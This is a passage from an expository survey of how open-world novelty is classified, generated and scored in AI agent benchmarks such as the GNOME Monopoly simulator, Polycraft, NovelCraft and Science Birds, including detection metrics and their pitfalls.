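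Balloch and colleagues then divide both kinds by the logical form of the change. A *unary* novelty concerns a property that one thing has by itself, such as its mass or whether it is locked. A *non-unary* novelty concerns a relation between things, such as which key fits a door. Among action novelties, a rule that the agent may now handle only blue objects is unary, because it depends on the colour of one object. A rule that the agent moves at half speed while carrying something is non-unary, because it depends on both the agent and its load.

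An agent that revises its knowledge piece by piece can register a unary change by correcting one entry in its description of one object. To register a non-unary change, it must represent pairs or larger groups of objects. An agent that stores only a list of properties for each object cannot record that the blue key now fits the yellow door.

It isn't always obvious whether a novelty is unary or relational. In one NovGrid novelty, the agent can pick up objects from two squares away instead of one. Balloch and colleagues describe this as a change to a *relational* condition, which is reasonable because distance holds between two things, but their table of examples lists it as unary.

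The scheme is narrower than SAIL-ON's because it leaves out other agents, so it doesn't cover the fan or an opponent with a new goal. It also assumes that the tested agent's task and rewards stay the same.

### What the change does to the task

Neither scheme so far shows whether a change is good or bad for the agent. A door that locks and a door that unlocks are both unary object novelties. Balloch and colleagues therefore add a third dimension, which compares the best solutions before and after the change:

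- After a *barrier* novelty, the best solutions are longer. A door that needed one key may now need two.
- After a *shortcut* novelty, they are shorter on average. A door that needed a key may now need none.
- After a *delta* novelty, they are the same. A door that needed one key may now need another.

"The same" has to mean the same length here, because fetching a different key is plainly a different solution.

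Pinto and colleagues instead classify a novelty by comparing the best performance any agent could achieve after the change with a baseline agent's performance before it. The novelty is a *bonus* if the first is higher, a *hazard* if it is lower, and *neutral* if the two are roughly equal.

Solution length and score often change together, but not always. Suppose a game awards one point for reaching the exit, however long that takes. A door that needs two keys is then a barrier because it makes the route longer, but it is also neutral because the best agents still earn the point. If the game deducts something for every step, the same door is a hazard. In CartPole, a longer run is better, so solution length isn't a useful measure of effort. The score-based categories still apply there. For example, a sideways force stronger than the agent's push is a hazard.

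The score-based categories have their own weakness because they compare a baseline agent's performance before the change with a perfect agent's performance after it. If the baseline agent passes 70% of ordinary levels and a perfect agent could pass 90%, a change that leaves every level exactly as hard as before would count as a bonus. Pinto and colleagues assume state-of-the-art baseline agents, which should keep this gap small in well-studied games. NovGrid's categories avoid the problem by comparing the best solutions before and after the change, but evaluators have to know what those solutions are.

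In a competitive game, the category also depends on the opponents. One novelty in the Monopoly simulator recolours every group of properties except one, so that the board has two colour groups instead of eight. Kejriwal and Thomas explain that an agent can then win by collecting railroads or by completing the one unchanged group. The change looks like a hazard because it closes most of the old routes to victory, but it could be a bonus if the opponents are fixed programs that keep pursuing groups they can't complete, since an agent that understands the new board might then win more often than before.

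### One changed key in every scheme

The example of the door that needs a different key shows how the schemes relate to each other. Its NovGrid label comes from Balloch and colleagues, and the other labels below follow from the schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Langley | Constraint transformation | Unlocking works as before but applies to a different key |
| SAIL-ON | Relations | Which key fits which door is a static relationship between two objects |
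| NovGrid, form of the change | Object, non-unary | The change concerns a key and a door together, and the agent's actions stay the same |
| NovGrid, effect on the task | Delta | The agent still needs one key, and the route is equally long |
| Pinto and colleagues | Neutral | The best agents can still score as well as before |

The first three labels describe the change itself, while the last two depend on the level's layout. The delta becomes a barrier if the new key is in a far corner, and the neutral novelty becomes a hazard if the agent loses points for each step.

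The terms "delta" and "neutral" also make the change sound milder than it is. They describe what is possible after the change, but an agent that has learned to fetch the yellow key will still fetch it and find the door locked. This was the change that the NovGrid agent needed long further training to overcome.

### Changes that fit two levels

Molineaux and colleagues, who wrote a formal test for each of the working group's eight levels, say the group meant the levels to be mutually exclusive. But the changed key passes two of these tests if the game's designers store a list of which key opens which door. Editing that list is an object novelty because it changes a relevant fact about an object, and a relation novelty because it changes a fixed relation between two objects.

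The designers could instead write the rule into the unlocking action, as a condition that the key be yellow. Changing "yellow" to "blue" then passes neither test and, on a strict reading, none of the other six, even though a player could not tell the two versions of the game apart. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that such choices of description have changed a novelty's level in practice.

Informal definitions leave at least as much room for interpretation. Chadwick and colleagues use a scenario in which an AI-controlled fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missile launchers. They class a launcher that becomes mobile as an "actions" novelty, and one that becomes mobile and moves towards the jet as an "interactions" novelty. An enemy jet that arrives halfway through counts as an event, although extra launchers count as agents. In slides from the previous year, *Characterizing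 Novelty in the DOD Domain*, Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022) put the same jet under "environment", a heading missing from their table of levels. They acknowledge that some novelties fit several levels and say they chose the best fit.

The Angry Birds examples raise the same difficulty. The fan and the storm both push objects to the right, but the fan counts as an agent and the storm as an event. A stronger push from Air Turbulence counts as a change in its actions, while a push in the opposite direction counts as a change in its goal. These labels depend on which parts of the game the designers regard as having purposes, and the working group accepts in its guidance that researchers will disagree about that.

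How evaluators classify a novelty can change the results reported for each level. Suppose an agent handles four of five action novelties (80%) and two of five interaction novelties (40%). If the evaluators reclassify one of the action novelties it handled as an interaction novelty, its scores become three of four (75%) and three of six (50%). With no change in the agent's behavior, the gap between the levels shrinks from 40 percentage points to 25.

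Comparing two agents at the same level is much more reliable than comparing results between levels, or between the same level in two games, provided that both agents faced the same novelties under the same labels. In *NovPhy*, each level contains a single novelty, applied to five kinds of physical task. The level 2 novelty is a fan, so a low score there shows that an agent handles the fan badly, but may reveal little about how it would handle other novelties at that level.

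Level numbers are even less reliable. *NovPhy* swaps relations and interactions, so its level 4 is level 5 elsewhere. It also describes the Monopoly simulator as covering the first three of the eight levels, which would be objects, agents and actions. But its examples, extra dice and a shuffled board, involve no new agents or behaviour. They fit the first three varieties on the old list, where Kejriwal and Thomas had placed them. Evaluators can avoid most of this confusion by publishing a score for each novelty with a description of the change, so readers can regroup the results.

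### Why shortcuts need a separate test

After a barrier novelty, the agent's usual method fails. For example, if a door that used to need one key now needs two, an agent that brings only one can't open it and gets no reward. The agent can tell from the failure that something has changed and roughly where to look.

A shortcut may give the agent no sign that anything has changed. Suppose a door that used to be locked is now unlocked, so the agent could reach the exit in 12 steps instead of the 20 it takes to fetch the key first. The agent still fetches the key, goes through the door and collects its usual reward. Everything it observes matches its expectations, because it never tries the door without the key. A monitor that compares observations with expectations therefore detects nothing, and further practice on the same route doesn't help.

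To find the shortcut, the agent has to try something it believes to be worse. This is *exploration*, and it lowers the agent's score whenever nothing has changed. It can also look very risky. In another NovGrid novelty, lava becomes harmless and opens new routes to the goal, but touching lava had always ended the game without a reward, so a well-trained agent has learned to avoid it. Balloch and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover the change without risk to itself by watching another agent walk across the lava unharmed.

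Some shortcuts are easy to notice. If each forward command moves the agent two squares instead of one, the best route takes fewer commands, but an agent that relies on its old habits may overshoot the key. How hard a shortcut is to discover therefore depends on whether the old method still works, which can't be determined from the length of the best solution or the best achievable score.

Some evaluators exclude these cases. Chadwick and colleagues set aside novelties that make the mission easier because they consider them unimportant. *NovPhy* includes changes that help the player, such as the fan, but no task can be solved without dealing with the novelty. It also pairs ordinary tasks with changed ones that always need a different solution. Its designers concede that this makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to notice that its old solution no longer works.

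That design is reasonable for measuring adaptation, but it favours agents that explore only after a failure. Such an agent can score very well on barriers while missing every silent shortcut, meaning one that leaves its old method working. An agent that keeps exploring when nothing seems wrong will lose points on the ordinary instances, and it cannot regain them on a benchmark without silent shortcuts.

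## Games and simulators, and how novelties are built into them

A novelty generator writes changes, such as a silent shortcut or a third die, into the software of a game or simulator. It should change one thing at a time, leave the task solvable, and keep the agent and the simulator able to communicate. The agent's developers should not see the novelties it produces.

"One thing" means one edit to the game, which may have many consequences. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of adding a third die to Monopoly. A player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next, because the two squares are two steps apart and the player must roll two ones. With three dice the lowest roll is three, so the move is impossible. Players also become less likely to land on two properties of the same colour in a row, which makes colour groups less profitable, while a full set of railroads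 still earns a lot. If the evaluators changed the rents at the same time, they couldn't tell which edit had caused an agent to fail.

Solvability is part of a stricter standard. In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues call a change "learnable" if it has three properties:

- *Relevance*: it affects performance on the task.
- *Noticeability*: it leads to different observations.
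- *Controllability*: in the changed world, some policy does better than the policy that was best in the old one.

The last property is easy to overlook. The overpowering sideways force in CartPole, for instance, is relevant and noticeable but not controllable.

The connection between agent and simulator can fail in two ways. An agent may crash when it receives an unknown colour name, which reveals a bug but little about its ability to adapt. Kejriwal and Thomas therefore run each agent for a trial period before the formal evaluation to check that it doesn't crash. The simulator's messages can also leak the novelty, since an agent could scan them for unfamiliar words and declare a novelty without understanding anything about the game. To prevent this, Kejriwal and Thomas rely on the "good faith" of teams, whom they expect to use only their agent's prior model of the game and whatever a player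 could observe during play.

### Monopoly in GNOME

Kejriwal and Thomas call their Monopoly simulator GNOME, short for Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments. Four players roll dice, buy and trade properties, and try to bankrupt one another. The agent plays against three programmed opponents that follow fixed strategies. It typically works from the simulator's logs rather than a picture of the board. Its score is the *win ratio*, the fraction of games it wins.

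GNOME can produce hundreds of novelties, and the SAIL-ON evaluations that Kejriwal and Thomas describe drew on a library of about 45 to 50. One published example stretches each of the two tax squares to five squares in a row. A player may then pay the $200 tax several times in one trip round the board, so it makes sense to keep cash in reserve. If an ordinary property is stretched instead, its owner will collect rent far more often, so a good player should try to buy it even at a very high price. Baker mentions novelties that change the rules directly, such as letting players build houses without owning a whole colour group, or ending the game after 100 turns.

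Some novelties can prevent a game from ending. In one demonstration of the board with two colour groups, Kejriwal and Thomas left only Boardwalk and Park Place unchanged. When different players owned those two, neither would sell, and the $200 that each player collected on passing Go kept them all from going bankrupt, so the game could go on forever. Evaluators who use such a novelty have to decide how to score an unfinished game, and that decision will affect the win ratio.

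The win ratio also depends on an agent's opponents. Kejriwal and Thomas found that the average performance of their strongest rule-based player could fall when a second copy of it joined the game. To compare two agents fairly, evaluators need to give them the same opponents as well as the same novelty.

### Polycraft and the pogo stick

Monopoly gives the agent a small set of legal moves on each turn, while the Minecraft-based Polycraft World AI Lab requires much longer plans in a three-dimensional world. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023) describes a simulator in which evaluators can change any aspect of a task during an evaluation.

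In its main task, the agent has to build a pogo stick. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *NovelCraft*, describe a plan of roughly 60 actions, even though moving any distance counts as only one:

1. Break trees to get logs.
2. Craft the logs into planks, and some of the planks into sticks.
3. At a work bench, craft a tree tap from planks and sticks.
4. Place the tap beside a tree that is still standing, and collect rubber.
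5. Go back to a work bench and craft the pogo stick.

The instructions published with the software, *PAL* by StephenGss, give exact recipes. One log makes four planks, two planks make four sticks, and a tree tap takes five planks and a stick. In this version, the pogo stick takes two sticks, a sack of rubber pellets, two blocks of titanium and two of diamond. Two logs provide enough wood for both the tap and the pogo stick. *NovelGym* (2024), a grid-world version of the task, describes the objects and actions in a formal planning language.

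The agent can ask for its inventory, the available recipes and the location of everything around it as structured text, or for the pixels on the screen. The simulator checks whether the agent completes the task and adds up a cost for its actions. By default, a game ends after 300 seconds or once the cost reaches 1,000,000.

Each step produces what the next one needs, so a novelty can be matched to the step it breaks. The axe and rubber-tree examples below come from *RAPid-Learn*, which uses a similar crafting task, and the others come from Feeney and colleagues.

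| Novelty | Step that fails | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fences block access to the trees | 1 | Find a way to the trees |
| Trees break only if the agent holds an axe | 1 | Select the axe, after picking it up in the harder version |
| Ordinary trees stop giving rubber and a new "rubber tree" appears | 4 | Tap the new tree, using an extra action to place the tap in the harder version |
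| Some of the trees give no rubber | 4 | Cut those trees for wood and save the others for the tap |
| A new kind of tree gives wood more efficiently | None | Cut the new trees first |

When some trees give no rubber, the plan fails at step 4, but the agent may have to change step 1. If it has already cut down the trees that still gave rubber, replanning after the failure may be too late for that game. It can do better in the next game if it remembers which trees to spare. The more efficient tree offers a shortcut that the agent can miss, because its usual way of building a pogo stick still works.

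In Polycraft's other task, hunter-gatherer, the agent searches a walled area for an object called a "macguffin" and takes it to a target block. Ordinary games also vary, because the software picks wall and floor textures from 32 variations and moves the three to five openings in the walls. An agent that reports a novelty whenever it sees an unfamiliar wall will therefore raise false alarms.

For formal tests, Polycraft's developers put the novelties into files that describe each game in advance. For training, they provide a command that generates variations of a novelty while the simulator is running. The command takes a seed, which selects one random variation, and an intensity from 0 to 100.

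### NovelCraft, a record of somebody else's game

Running Polycraft takes time, and two agents that behave differently will see different things. Feeney and colleagues avoided both problems by recording an agent and publishing the recordings as a dataset, NovelCraft. Each *episode* is one attempt to craft the pogo stick and contains, for every step, a 256 by 256 pixel colour image and a text file that lists the name and position of every object, including those out of view. Researchers use the dataset to test detectors, which are programs that look for novelties in the images, the text or both.

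The NovelCraft dataset contains 53 kinds of modification. Two, the fences and the more efficient trees, affect how the agent plays. The other 51 are objects such as jukeboxes and explosives that neither help nor hinder it. Feeney and colleagues treat the fences and three of the objects as part of the normal world, so the detectors' training data includes them. Of the 44 novel kinds in the final test, only the more efficient tree affects the task. A detector can score very well by spotting unfamiliar objects, whether or not it can tell which ones affect the task.

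It also has to find the novel objects in a recording made by an agent that wasn't looking for them. That agent used only the text description of the world, not the images, so it never turned to inspect anything strange. Feeney and colleagues filtered out images in which novel objects filled less than 1% of the picture, which left 3,530 of the 20,988 images from the novel test episodes, or about one in six.

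A detector that works on recordings can't interact with the environment, so it can't be used to test adaptation. Detection is limited too. If trees stopped giving rubber without looking different, the recording would contain evidence of the change only if the original agent happened to tap one. The detector also can't check a suspicion before raising an alarm, as an acting agent could.

Every detector tested on NovelCraft receives the same evidence, which makes comparisons much cleaner. Feeney and colleagues found that combining images with the text description could lead to earlier detection. This result is useful for building the monitoring part of an agent, but a good score on NovelCraft does not mean that an agent with this detector would finish its pogo stick in a changed world.

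### Science Birds

Science Birds is a research copy of Angry Birds. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, extends it into a test of open-world learning. The player chooses only where to release each bird from the slingshot and when to tap the screen to use its special power. After the release, the outcome depends almost entirely on the game's physics.

The agent can request a screenshot or a list of the objects in view. The list gives each object's outline, its colours and a number for tracking it over time. Xue and colleagues added the list because errors in computer vision can distort a test of physical reasoning. The list doesn't include properties such as drag or bounciness, so the agent has to infer those from how the objects move. In the competition Xue and colleagues ran on the test-bed in 2021, an agent received the game's score for a level only if it destroyed every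 pig, and otherwise got zero.

The test-bed includes twelve sample novelties, two of which raise a block's drag, the resistance that slows it down, from 1 to 25. One adds a new type of block that otherwise behaves like wood, and the other changes the ordinary wooden blocks. An agent can see that the new block is unfamiliar before the first shot, but the altered wood looks normal, so the agent can detect that change only when something hits a block. An agent that handles the first novelty but misses the second probably depends on appearance to notice change.

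Another sample novelty rotates both the screenshot and the object list by 180 degrees. The messages keep their usual format, so the software still works, but the agent has to discover that the scene is upside down. Other samples triple the damage that wooden blocks can take, or raise the bounciness of red birds from 0.3 to 0.9.

Xue and colleagues also included a program that builds an unlimited number of ordinary levels. It differs from a novelty generator because it only rearranges familiar blocks. Evaluators need both, since an agent that met the altered wood in only one level could pass by memorising a shot. But a varied set of levels may include some where the agent can hit the pigs without touching the wood. The task templates in *NovPhy* rule out such levels.

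### Novelties proposed by software and chosen by people

In all three domains, people who know the game well invented most of the changes. Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that this biases the tests, because an agent that can handle changes people thought of may not be able to handle changes nobody thought of. Their alternative method randomly edits a formal description of a domain, using 24 kinds of operation. They estimate that single edits can produce at least 42,794 changed versions of one standard planning problem and more than 1.5 million of another.

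Most of these versions would make poor tests, so Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, have a software developer sort them. The developer describes the domain in the formal language that Molineaux and colleagues built, generates at least 100 candidates, reads through them and picks a promising one. The developer then writes it into the real simulator by hand and measures how a baseline agent performs with and without it. If the effect is too small, the developer adjusts the novelty or discards it. Excluding the initial description, this takes two to four hours per novelty.

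Bercasio and colleagues tried this on GNOME with an agent trained by reinforcement learning and three identical opponents. To establish how it performed before any novelty, they ran 20 sets of 10,000 ordinary games, each set with a different random seed. The agent won an average of 6,943 games per set, or 69%, with a standard deviation of about 46 games. They then ran each of 12 novelties for three sets of 10,000 games and graded its "viability" by how far it moved the agent's win rate in either direction:

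- *Low*: a change of 0.66% to 4%
- *Medium*: a change of 4% to 9%
- *High*: a change of more than 9%

These percentages must be relative to the original win rate, because one novelty produced a fall of 99.9% and the agent's original win rate was only 69%. A "high" novelty therefore needs to change the win rate by only about six percentage points. Eleven of the 12 novelties were high and the other was medium. A developer had chosen the 12 and could revise or replace weak ones, so this result doesn't show that 11 in 12 of the generator's raw ideas would work.

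The table gives five of the 12, with the average relative change over the three sets and the win rate that it implies.

| Novelty | Relative change | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players lose $500 when they pass Go | +5% | 73% |
| Players gain $1,000 when they pass Go | −21% | 55% |
| Players gain $25 at the end of each turn | −27% | 51% |
| Players move only when the dice match | −28% | 50% |
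| Players pay rent only if the property's owner is in jail | −99.9% | Below 0.1% |

The changes that hand out money lower the baseline agent's win rate, and the one that takes money away raises it. This is likely because the agent normally wins by bankrupting weaker opponents, and extra cash keeps them in the game.

The jail novelty shows a weakness of grading by win rate. In this version of Monopoly, players leave jail automatically after one turn, so hardly anyone would pay rent and few players would go bankrupt. The agent's win rate may have collapsed because most games had no winner. If so, no agent could have done much better and the novelty fails the test of controllability, but the grading scheme still rates it "high".

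### What the filter lets through

Filtering novelties by one agent's win rate biases a benchmark towards changes that affect that agent. Suppose two agents are equally able, and that of 20 candidate novelties, ten hurt only the first agent and ten hurt only the second. If the evaluators keep only the novelties that change the first agent's score, they will keep the ten that hurt it. The second agent will then look completely robust, although it would have failed as often as the first on the full set. The bias is worst when the agent used for filtering is also the baseline, because almost any other agent will seem to adapt better.

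The filter counts both rises and falls in performance, so a novelty that makes the game easier can pass, but only if the baseline agent has room to improve. Bercasio and colleagues also tested six novelties in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where their agent won 99.1% of ordinary games. All six got the grade "high", and they cut the agent's win rate to between 0% and 53%. No novelty could have raised the win rate by more than one percentage point, so only novelties that lowered it could pass the filter.

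The filter rejects silent shortcuts in any domain because they don't change the baseline agent's score. Evaluators might therefore discard a novelty that tests whether agents explore.

Dannenhauer and colleagues used a method that can catch such cases. A planning program made one plan with knowledge of the changed rules and another with only the old rules, and they ran both plans in the changed world. If the results differed on any of ten problems, they counted the novelty as relevant. For example, if a locked door has become unlocked, the informed plan goes straight to the exit while the other fetches the key first, so the novelty is relevant. The method measures the value of knowing about the change, which is closer to what a test of adaptation needs than a drop in one agent's score. But it requires a formal model and a planner that can solve the game, and few domains as complicated as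 Monopoly are likely to have both. Dannenhauer and colleagues tried it on one planning domain and left the tests for noticeability and controllability to later work.

Singh and colleagues' newer generator for command-line tasks keeps a change only if the old solution fails and an adapted one succeeds. A single language model must solve each task before the task enters the benchmark, which removes impossible tasks but also excludes changes that are too hard for that model. Testing with several agents built on different principles, and keeping a novelty if it affects any of them, would reduce the bias in either kind of filter.

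### Secrecy and what happens after publication

A well-filtered novelty can still lose its value once developers know about it. The 2021 Science Birds competition used six novelties unknown to the entrants, including an egg-shaped object that deducted 10,000 points when hit and a bird that slid along the ground. Xue and colleagues then listed all six in their paper, so anyone can now write an agent that avoids the egg-shaped object. The 2021 scores remain valid, but comparing them with a later agent's score would be unfair to the original entrants.

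Developers who try ten versions of an agent on the published novelties and keep the best one have fitted the agent to those novelties, even if they never wrote a rule for any of them. Kejriwal and Thomas call this model-selection bias, and avoiding it was one of their main reasons for separating GNOME's generator from the development of agents.

The organizers published one example generator for teams to practise on and kept the generator used in evaluations private. From time to time they also released small sets of the hidden novelties, so that teams could learn from their failures before facing the rest. Each release, however, left fewer hidden novelties for testing and gave teams a better idea of what the remaining ones were like.

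Generators with adjustable parameters can hide the exact value of a change from developers, but not the kind of change. GNOME can draw a new number of dice, from three to five, at the start of every changed game, and Polycraft's training command can vary a novelty's seed and intensity. A developer who knows about the dice novelty can't prepare for one particular number, but can easily write an agent that counts the dice.

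A generator that edits the rules reveals much less about future tests, because a developer who knows the list of operations still can't predict which of a million edits will come up. Bercasio and colleagues could therefore publish theirs without giving away any future test. Developers can still train on its output. Singh and colleagues found that training on generated novelties improved performance on held-out ones. This is progress if the aim is an agent that copes with changes of that kind. To find out whether the agent also copes with unfamiliar kinds of change, evaluators would have to withhold whole types of operation from the public version.

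Regularly replacing the private set looks practical. Creating 50 new novelties, roughly as many as GNOME's evaluation library contains, would take 100 to 200 hours at two to four hours each. Evaluators could then publish the old set, which would let outsiders check past results. Scores from different years would come from different tests, so evaluators would also need to run some older agents on each new set.

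## When the change arrives and how noticing it is scored

Evaluators also have to decide when to introduce each hidden novelty. An agent that can predict the timing can report a change without noticing it. A badly chosen score can also reward an agent for reporting a change too early.

### The standard trial

Pinto and colleagues set out a general protocol, which Xue and colleagues and *NovPhy* follow with small variations. The agent trains only on ordinary instances. Each trial then runs as follows:

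1. The agent works through a sequence of ordinary instances without knowing how many there are. It attempts each one once, in a fixed order.
2. At onset, the evaluators switch to changed instances. Every later instance in the trial contains the same novelty, and the agent doesn't know how many of these there are either.
3. For each instance, the evaluators record the agent's task score and the probability it assigns to a change having occurred. The agent sets its own threshold, and any probability above it counts as a declaration.
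4. At the end of the trial, the evaluators reset the agent to its initial state.

Evaluators run many trials with each novelty because a single result may be luck. The agent may learn during a trial but carries nothing over to the next. If it kept what it learned, a novelty would be new only in the first trial that used it, and the agent could also learn when changes tend to come.

Domains differ in how the agent declares a novelty. In the Monopoly simulator GNOME, it sends a yes-or-no signal once it is confident. In Polycraft, it issues a command that can include the novelty's level, a degree of confidence and a message. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* also describes a version of the test in which the simulator tells the agent which phase it is in, so only adaptation is tested.

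In the command-line tasks from Singh and colleagues, the folder is read-only from the agent's first command, so there is no period before the change in which the agent could raise a false alarm.

### Between games or in the middle of one

GNOME applies its changes at the start of a game, so each game has one set of rules and its result clearly belongs to one phase. A change partway through an instance is closer to the case of Langley's underwater vehicle, which meets new currents mid-mission while already following a plan. Such a change is also harder to score, because evaluators must decide how to treat an instance that was ordinary for half its length.

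When changes arrive between games, evaluators usually measure detection delay as a number of games. Kejriwal and Thomas found that Monopoly games with extra dice or stretched squares end within 200 to 500 trips round the board per player. An agent that declares the change at the end of the first such game gets a perfect score for delay, even if it needed hundreds of turns to notice. In Angry Birds, an agent must notice within a few shots to get the same score.

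*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts time steps instead, starting from the first step at which the novelty is observable, which may be well after onset. For example, if no bird touches the altered wood in the first two changed levels of a Science Birds trial, counting from onset adds two levels to the agent's detection delay even though it could not have observed the change. Counting from the first observable step is fairer, but evaluators have to establish when that step occurred in every run.

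### Random onset and the averaged curve

Langley proposed presenting results as a *novelty response curve*, which plots performance over time and marks each change. Performance should fall after a change and recover as the agent adapts, so a run with several changes gives a scalloped line. A single run is unreliable, so Langley wanted the curve to average tens of runs.

Langley also wanted the changes to come at random intervals so that agents could not anticipate them, but this makes it difficult to average results across runs. Suppose an agent passes 80% of ordinary levels, drops to 20% for the first five changed levels, and then returns to 80%. If the change comes after 10 levels in half of the runs and after 20 in the other half, the averaged curve has two dips to 50%, although every run had a single dip to 20%.

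One of the two remedies Langley considers is to stretch or shrink the segments between changes until they line up, but this would lose information about speed. A five-level recovery fills a tenth of a 50-level segment and a twentieth of a 100-level one, so after rescaling it would look twice as fast in the longer segment.

The other remedy is to measure separately how long the agent takes to detect each change and how fast its performance improves after detection. This helps researchers tell whether monitoring or repair is at fault. But some agents recover without ever declaring a change, so their improvement can't be measured from the point of detection.

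When each trial has only one change, evaluators can use a simpler method and number the instances from the known onset. *NovPhy* plots ordinary tasks at positions −40 to −1 and changed tasks from 0 onwards. Only trials with a long ordinary stretch reach the far left of the plot, so that part is based on few trials, but the recoveries line up exactly.

Balloch and colleagues avoided the problem by changing their grid world at a fixed point in training. The predictable timing did no harm because their agent could not exploit it, but it would matter a great deal in a test of detection.

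### Three measures of detection

Pinto and colleagues propose three measures:

- *Correctly detected trials* (CDT) is the share of trials in which the agent declares a change at least once after onset and never before it.
- *Wrongly detected trials* (WDT) is the share in which the agent raises at least one false alarm.
- *Instances to detect novelty* (IDN) is the delay: the number of changed instances that the agent misses before its first correct declaration, averaged over the correctly detected trials only.

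For a set of |T| trials, let FP be the number of false alarms in a trial, TP the number of changed instances at which the agent reports a change, and n the number of changed instances before the first such report. Then:

CDT = (trials with FP = 0 and TP > 0) / |T|

WDT = (trials with FP > 0) / |T|

IDN = average of n over the trials with FP = 0 and TP > 0

In the remaining trials, a share of 1 − CDT − WDT, the agent never declares anything.

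If the change comes after 15 ordinary instances and the agent first declares it at instance 20, the agent has missed instances 16 to 19 and its delay is 4. *NovPhy* and Xue et al. also count the instance of the declaration, so their delay would be 5. The best possible delay is 0 under the first method and 1 under the second. An agent can't detect every novelty that quickly, since some, such as a loaded die, become apparent only over many rolls.

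A single false alarm fails the trial, whether it comes at the first instance or just before the real change. Pinto and colleagues argue that an agent that declares a change too early doesn't know how close the real one is, so it deserves no credit for a near miss.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

An alternative is *accuracy*, the share of all instances that the agent correctly labels as ordinary or changed. *Balanced accuracy* calculates this share for each phase and averages the two, so the longer phase doesn't count for more. The table applies both to a trial with 15 ordinary instances followed by 100 changed ones.

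| What the agent does | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Result under Pinto's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm at instance 8 and keeps it up | 93% | 0.73 | Fails, false alarm |
| Raises the alarm at instance 1 and keeps it up | 87% | 0.50 | Fails, false alarm |
| Never declares a change | 13% | 0.50 | Fails, no detection |
| Declares a change at instance 46 and keeps to it | 74% | 0.85 | Passes, delay of 30 |

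The first agent mislabels only instances 8 to 15, so it is right on 107 of 115, but it raised the alarm before anything had changed. The last agent was slow but detected the change after it happened, as the test requires, yet its accuracy is 19 percentage points lower.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the length of each phase. With 100 ordinary instances and 15 changed ones, the accuracy of the agent that never declares a change would rise from 13% to 87%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, but it still gives 0.5 both to an agent that always declares a change and to one that never does, though neither has detected anything. None of these figures shows how long an agent took to detect a change.

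### The formulas in SAIL-ON's documentation

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* defines three similar measures, M2, M2.1 and M1. They belong to a software library that, according to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client's documentation!*, helps evaluate "vision centric" agents. The library's tasks include classifying images and transcribing documents, so the teams that ran the games may have used different code.

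| Measure | Pinto and colleagues | SAIL-ON documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trial | A declaration after onset and none before | A declaration after onset |
| False-alarm trial | At least one declaration before onset | The same |
| Delay | Changed instances missed before the first correct declaration | All changed instances missed in the trial |

The difference in the first row matters most. The documentation's formula for a correctly detected trial has no condition about earlier false alarms. On a literal reading, the agent that raised the alarm at instance 8 and kept it up passes with a perfect delay. An agent that declared a change at the first instance of every trial would score 100% on M2. Only M2.1, the share of false-alarm trials, would reveal the problem, since it would also be 100%.

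The evaluators seem to have applied the stricter rule, at least in the games. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* reports that the evaluation group's measure for Monopoly counted a detection only if no false positive came before it. *NovPhy* also presents the stricter rule as SAIL-ON's standard.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Metric API*, a description of the library's code, includes a function that takes the true onset and the point at which the agent declared a change. The function returns whether the agent detected the change and, separately, whether it did so early. The description doesn't specify whether an early declaration also counts as a detection, so a published detection rate should always appear next to the false-alarm rate.

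The two definitions of delay give different results when an agent declares a change and then goes back to reporting none. Suppose it misses four changed instances, declares a change at the fifth, and then reports no change for the next ten. Its delay is 4 by Pinto's formula and 14 by the one in the documentation. The code is described as counting only up to the first correct declaration, so it would also give 4.

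An average detection delay can also include trials in which the agent detects nothing. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), Peng, Balloch and Riedl tested a Monopoly detector on novelties that an independent team had devised and kept secret. It detected 73.8% of them and raised no false alarms in games without a novelty. Every successful detection took one step, but they report an average delay of 5.86 steps because they also count the length of the games in which the detector found nothing. Pinto's formula would exclude those games from the delay, so they would only lower the detection rate.

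### Two agents in Angry Birds

Pinto and colleagues tested their measures on two agents, A and B, designed to handle novelty in Angry Birds. They ran 50 trials with each of 18 novelties. Every trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones. The table shows some of the results, with the novelties identified by number.

| Agent | Novelty | Accuracy | Correctly detected | False alarms | Delay in levels |
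|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.16 | 0% | 10% | None detected |
| B | 1 | 0.27 | 60% | 0% | 44.3 |
| B | 8 | 0.14 | 54% | 0% | 52.9 |
| A | 18 | 0.35 | 44% | 4% | 31.6 |
| B | 7 | 0.35 | 74% | 2% | 39.2 |
| A | 15 | 0.93 | 84% | 16% | 8.8 |
| B | 15 | 0.93 | 100% | 0% | 8.3 |
| B | 14 | 0.96 | 100% | 0% | 4.3 |

On novelty 15, the two agents have the same accuracy, but A raised a false alarm in 16% of its trials and B in none. The two results with the same accuracy of 0.35 are just as misleading, since one agent detected its novelty in 44% of trials and the other in 74%.

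Agent A's accuracy on novelty 1 is slightly higher than agent B's on novelty 8, although A never detected its novelty correctly. The advantage apparently came from false alarms. In a tenth of its trials, A reported a novelty before anything had changed and kept reporting it, so it labeled the changed levels correctly.

Agent B's result on novelty 8 shows a weakness in Pinto's measures. B declared a change in 54% of trials, after about 53 of the 100 changed levels. If it had kept reporting the change for the remaining 47, it would have labelled about 25% of all changed levels correctly, since 0.54 × 47 is roughly 25. The actual figure is 4%, so B must usually have gone back to reporting no change soon afterwards.

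The measures assume that agents don't waver like this. For agents that do, Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter measure that counts only trials where the agent stays above its threshold until the end. By that standard, B's 54% would probably be far lower.

### Fast or reliable

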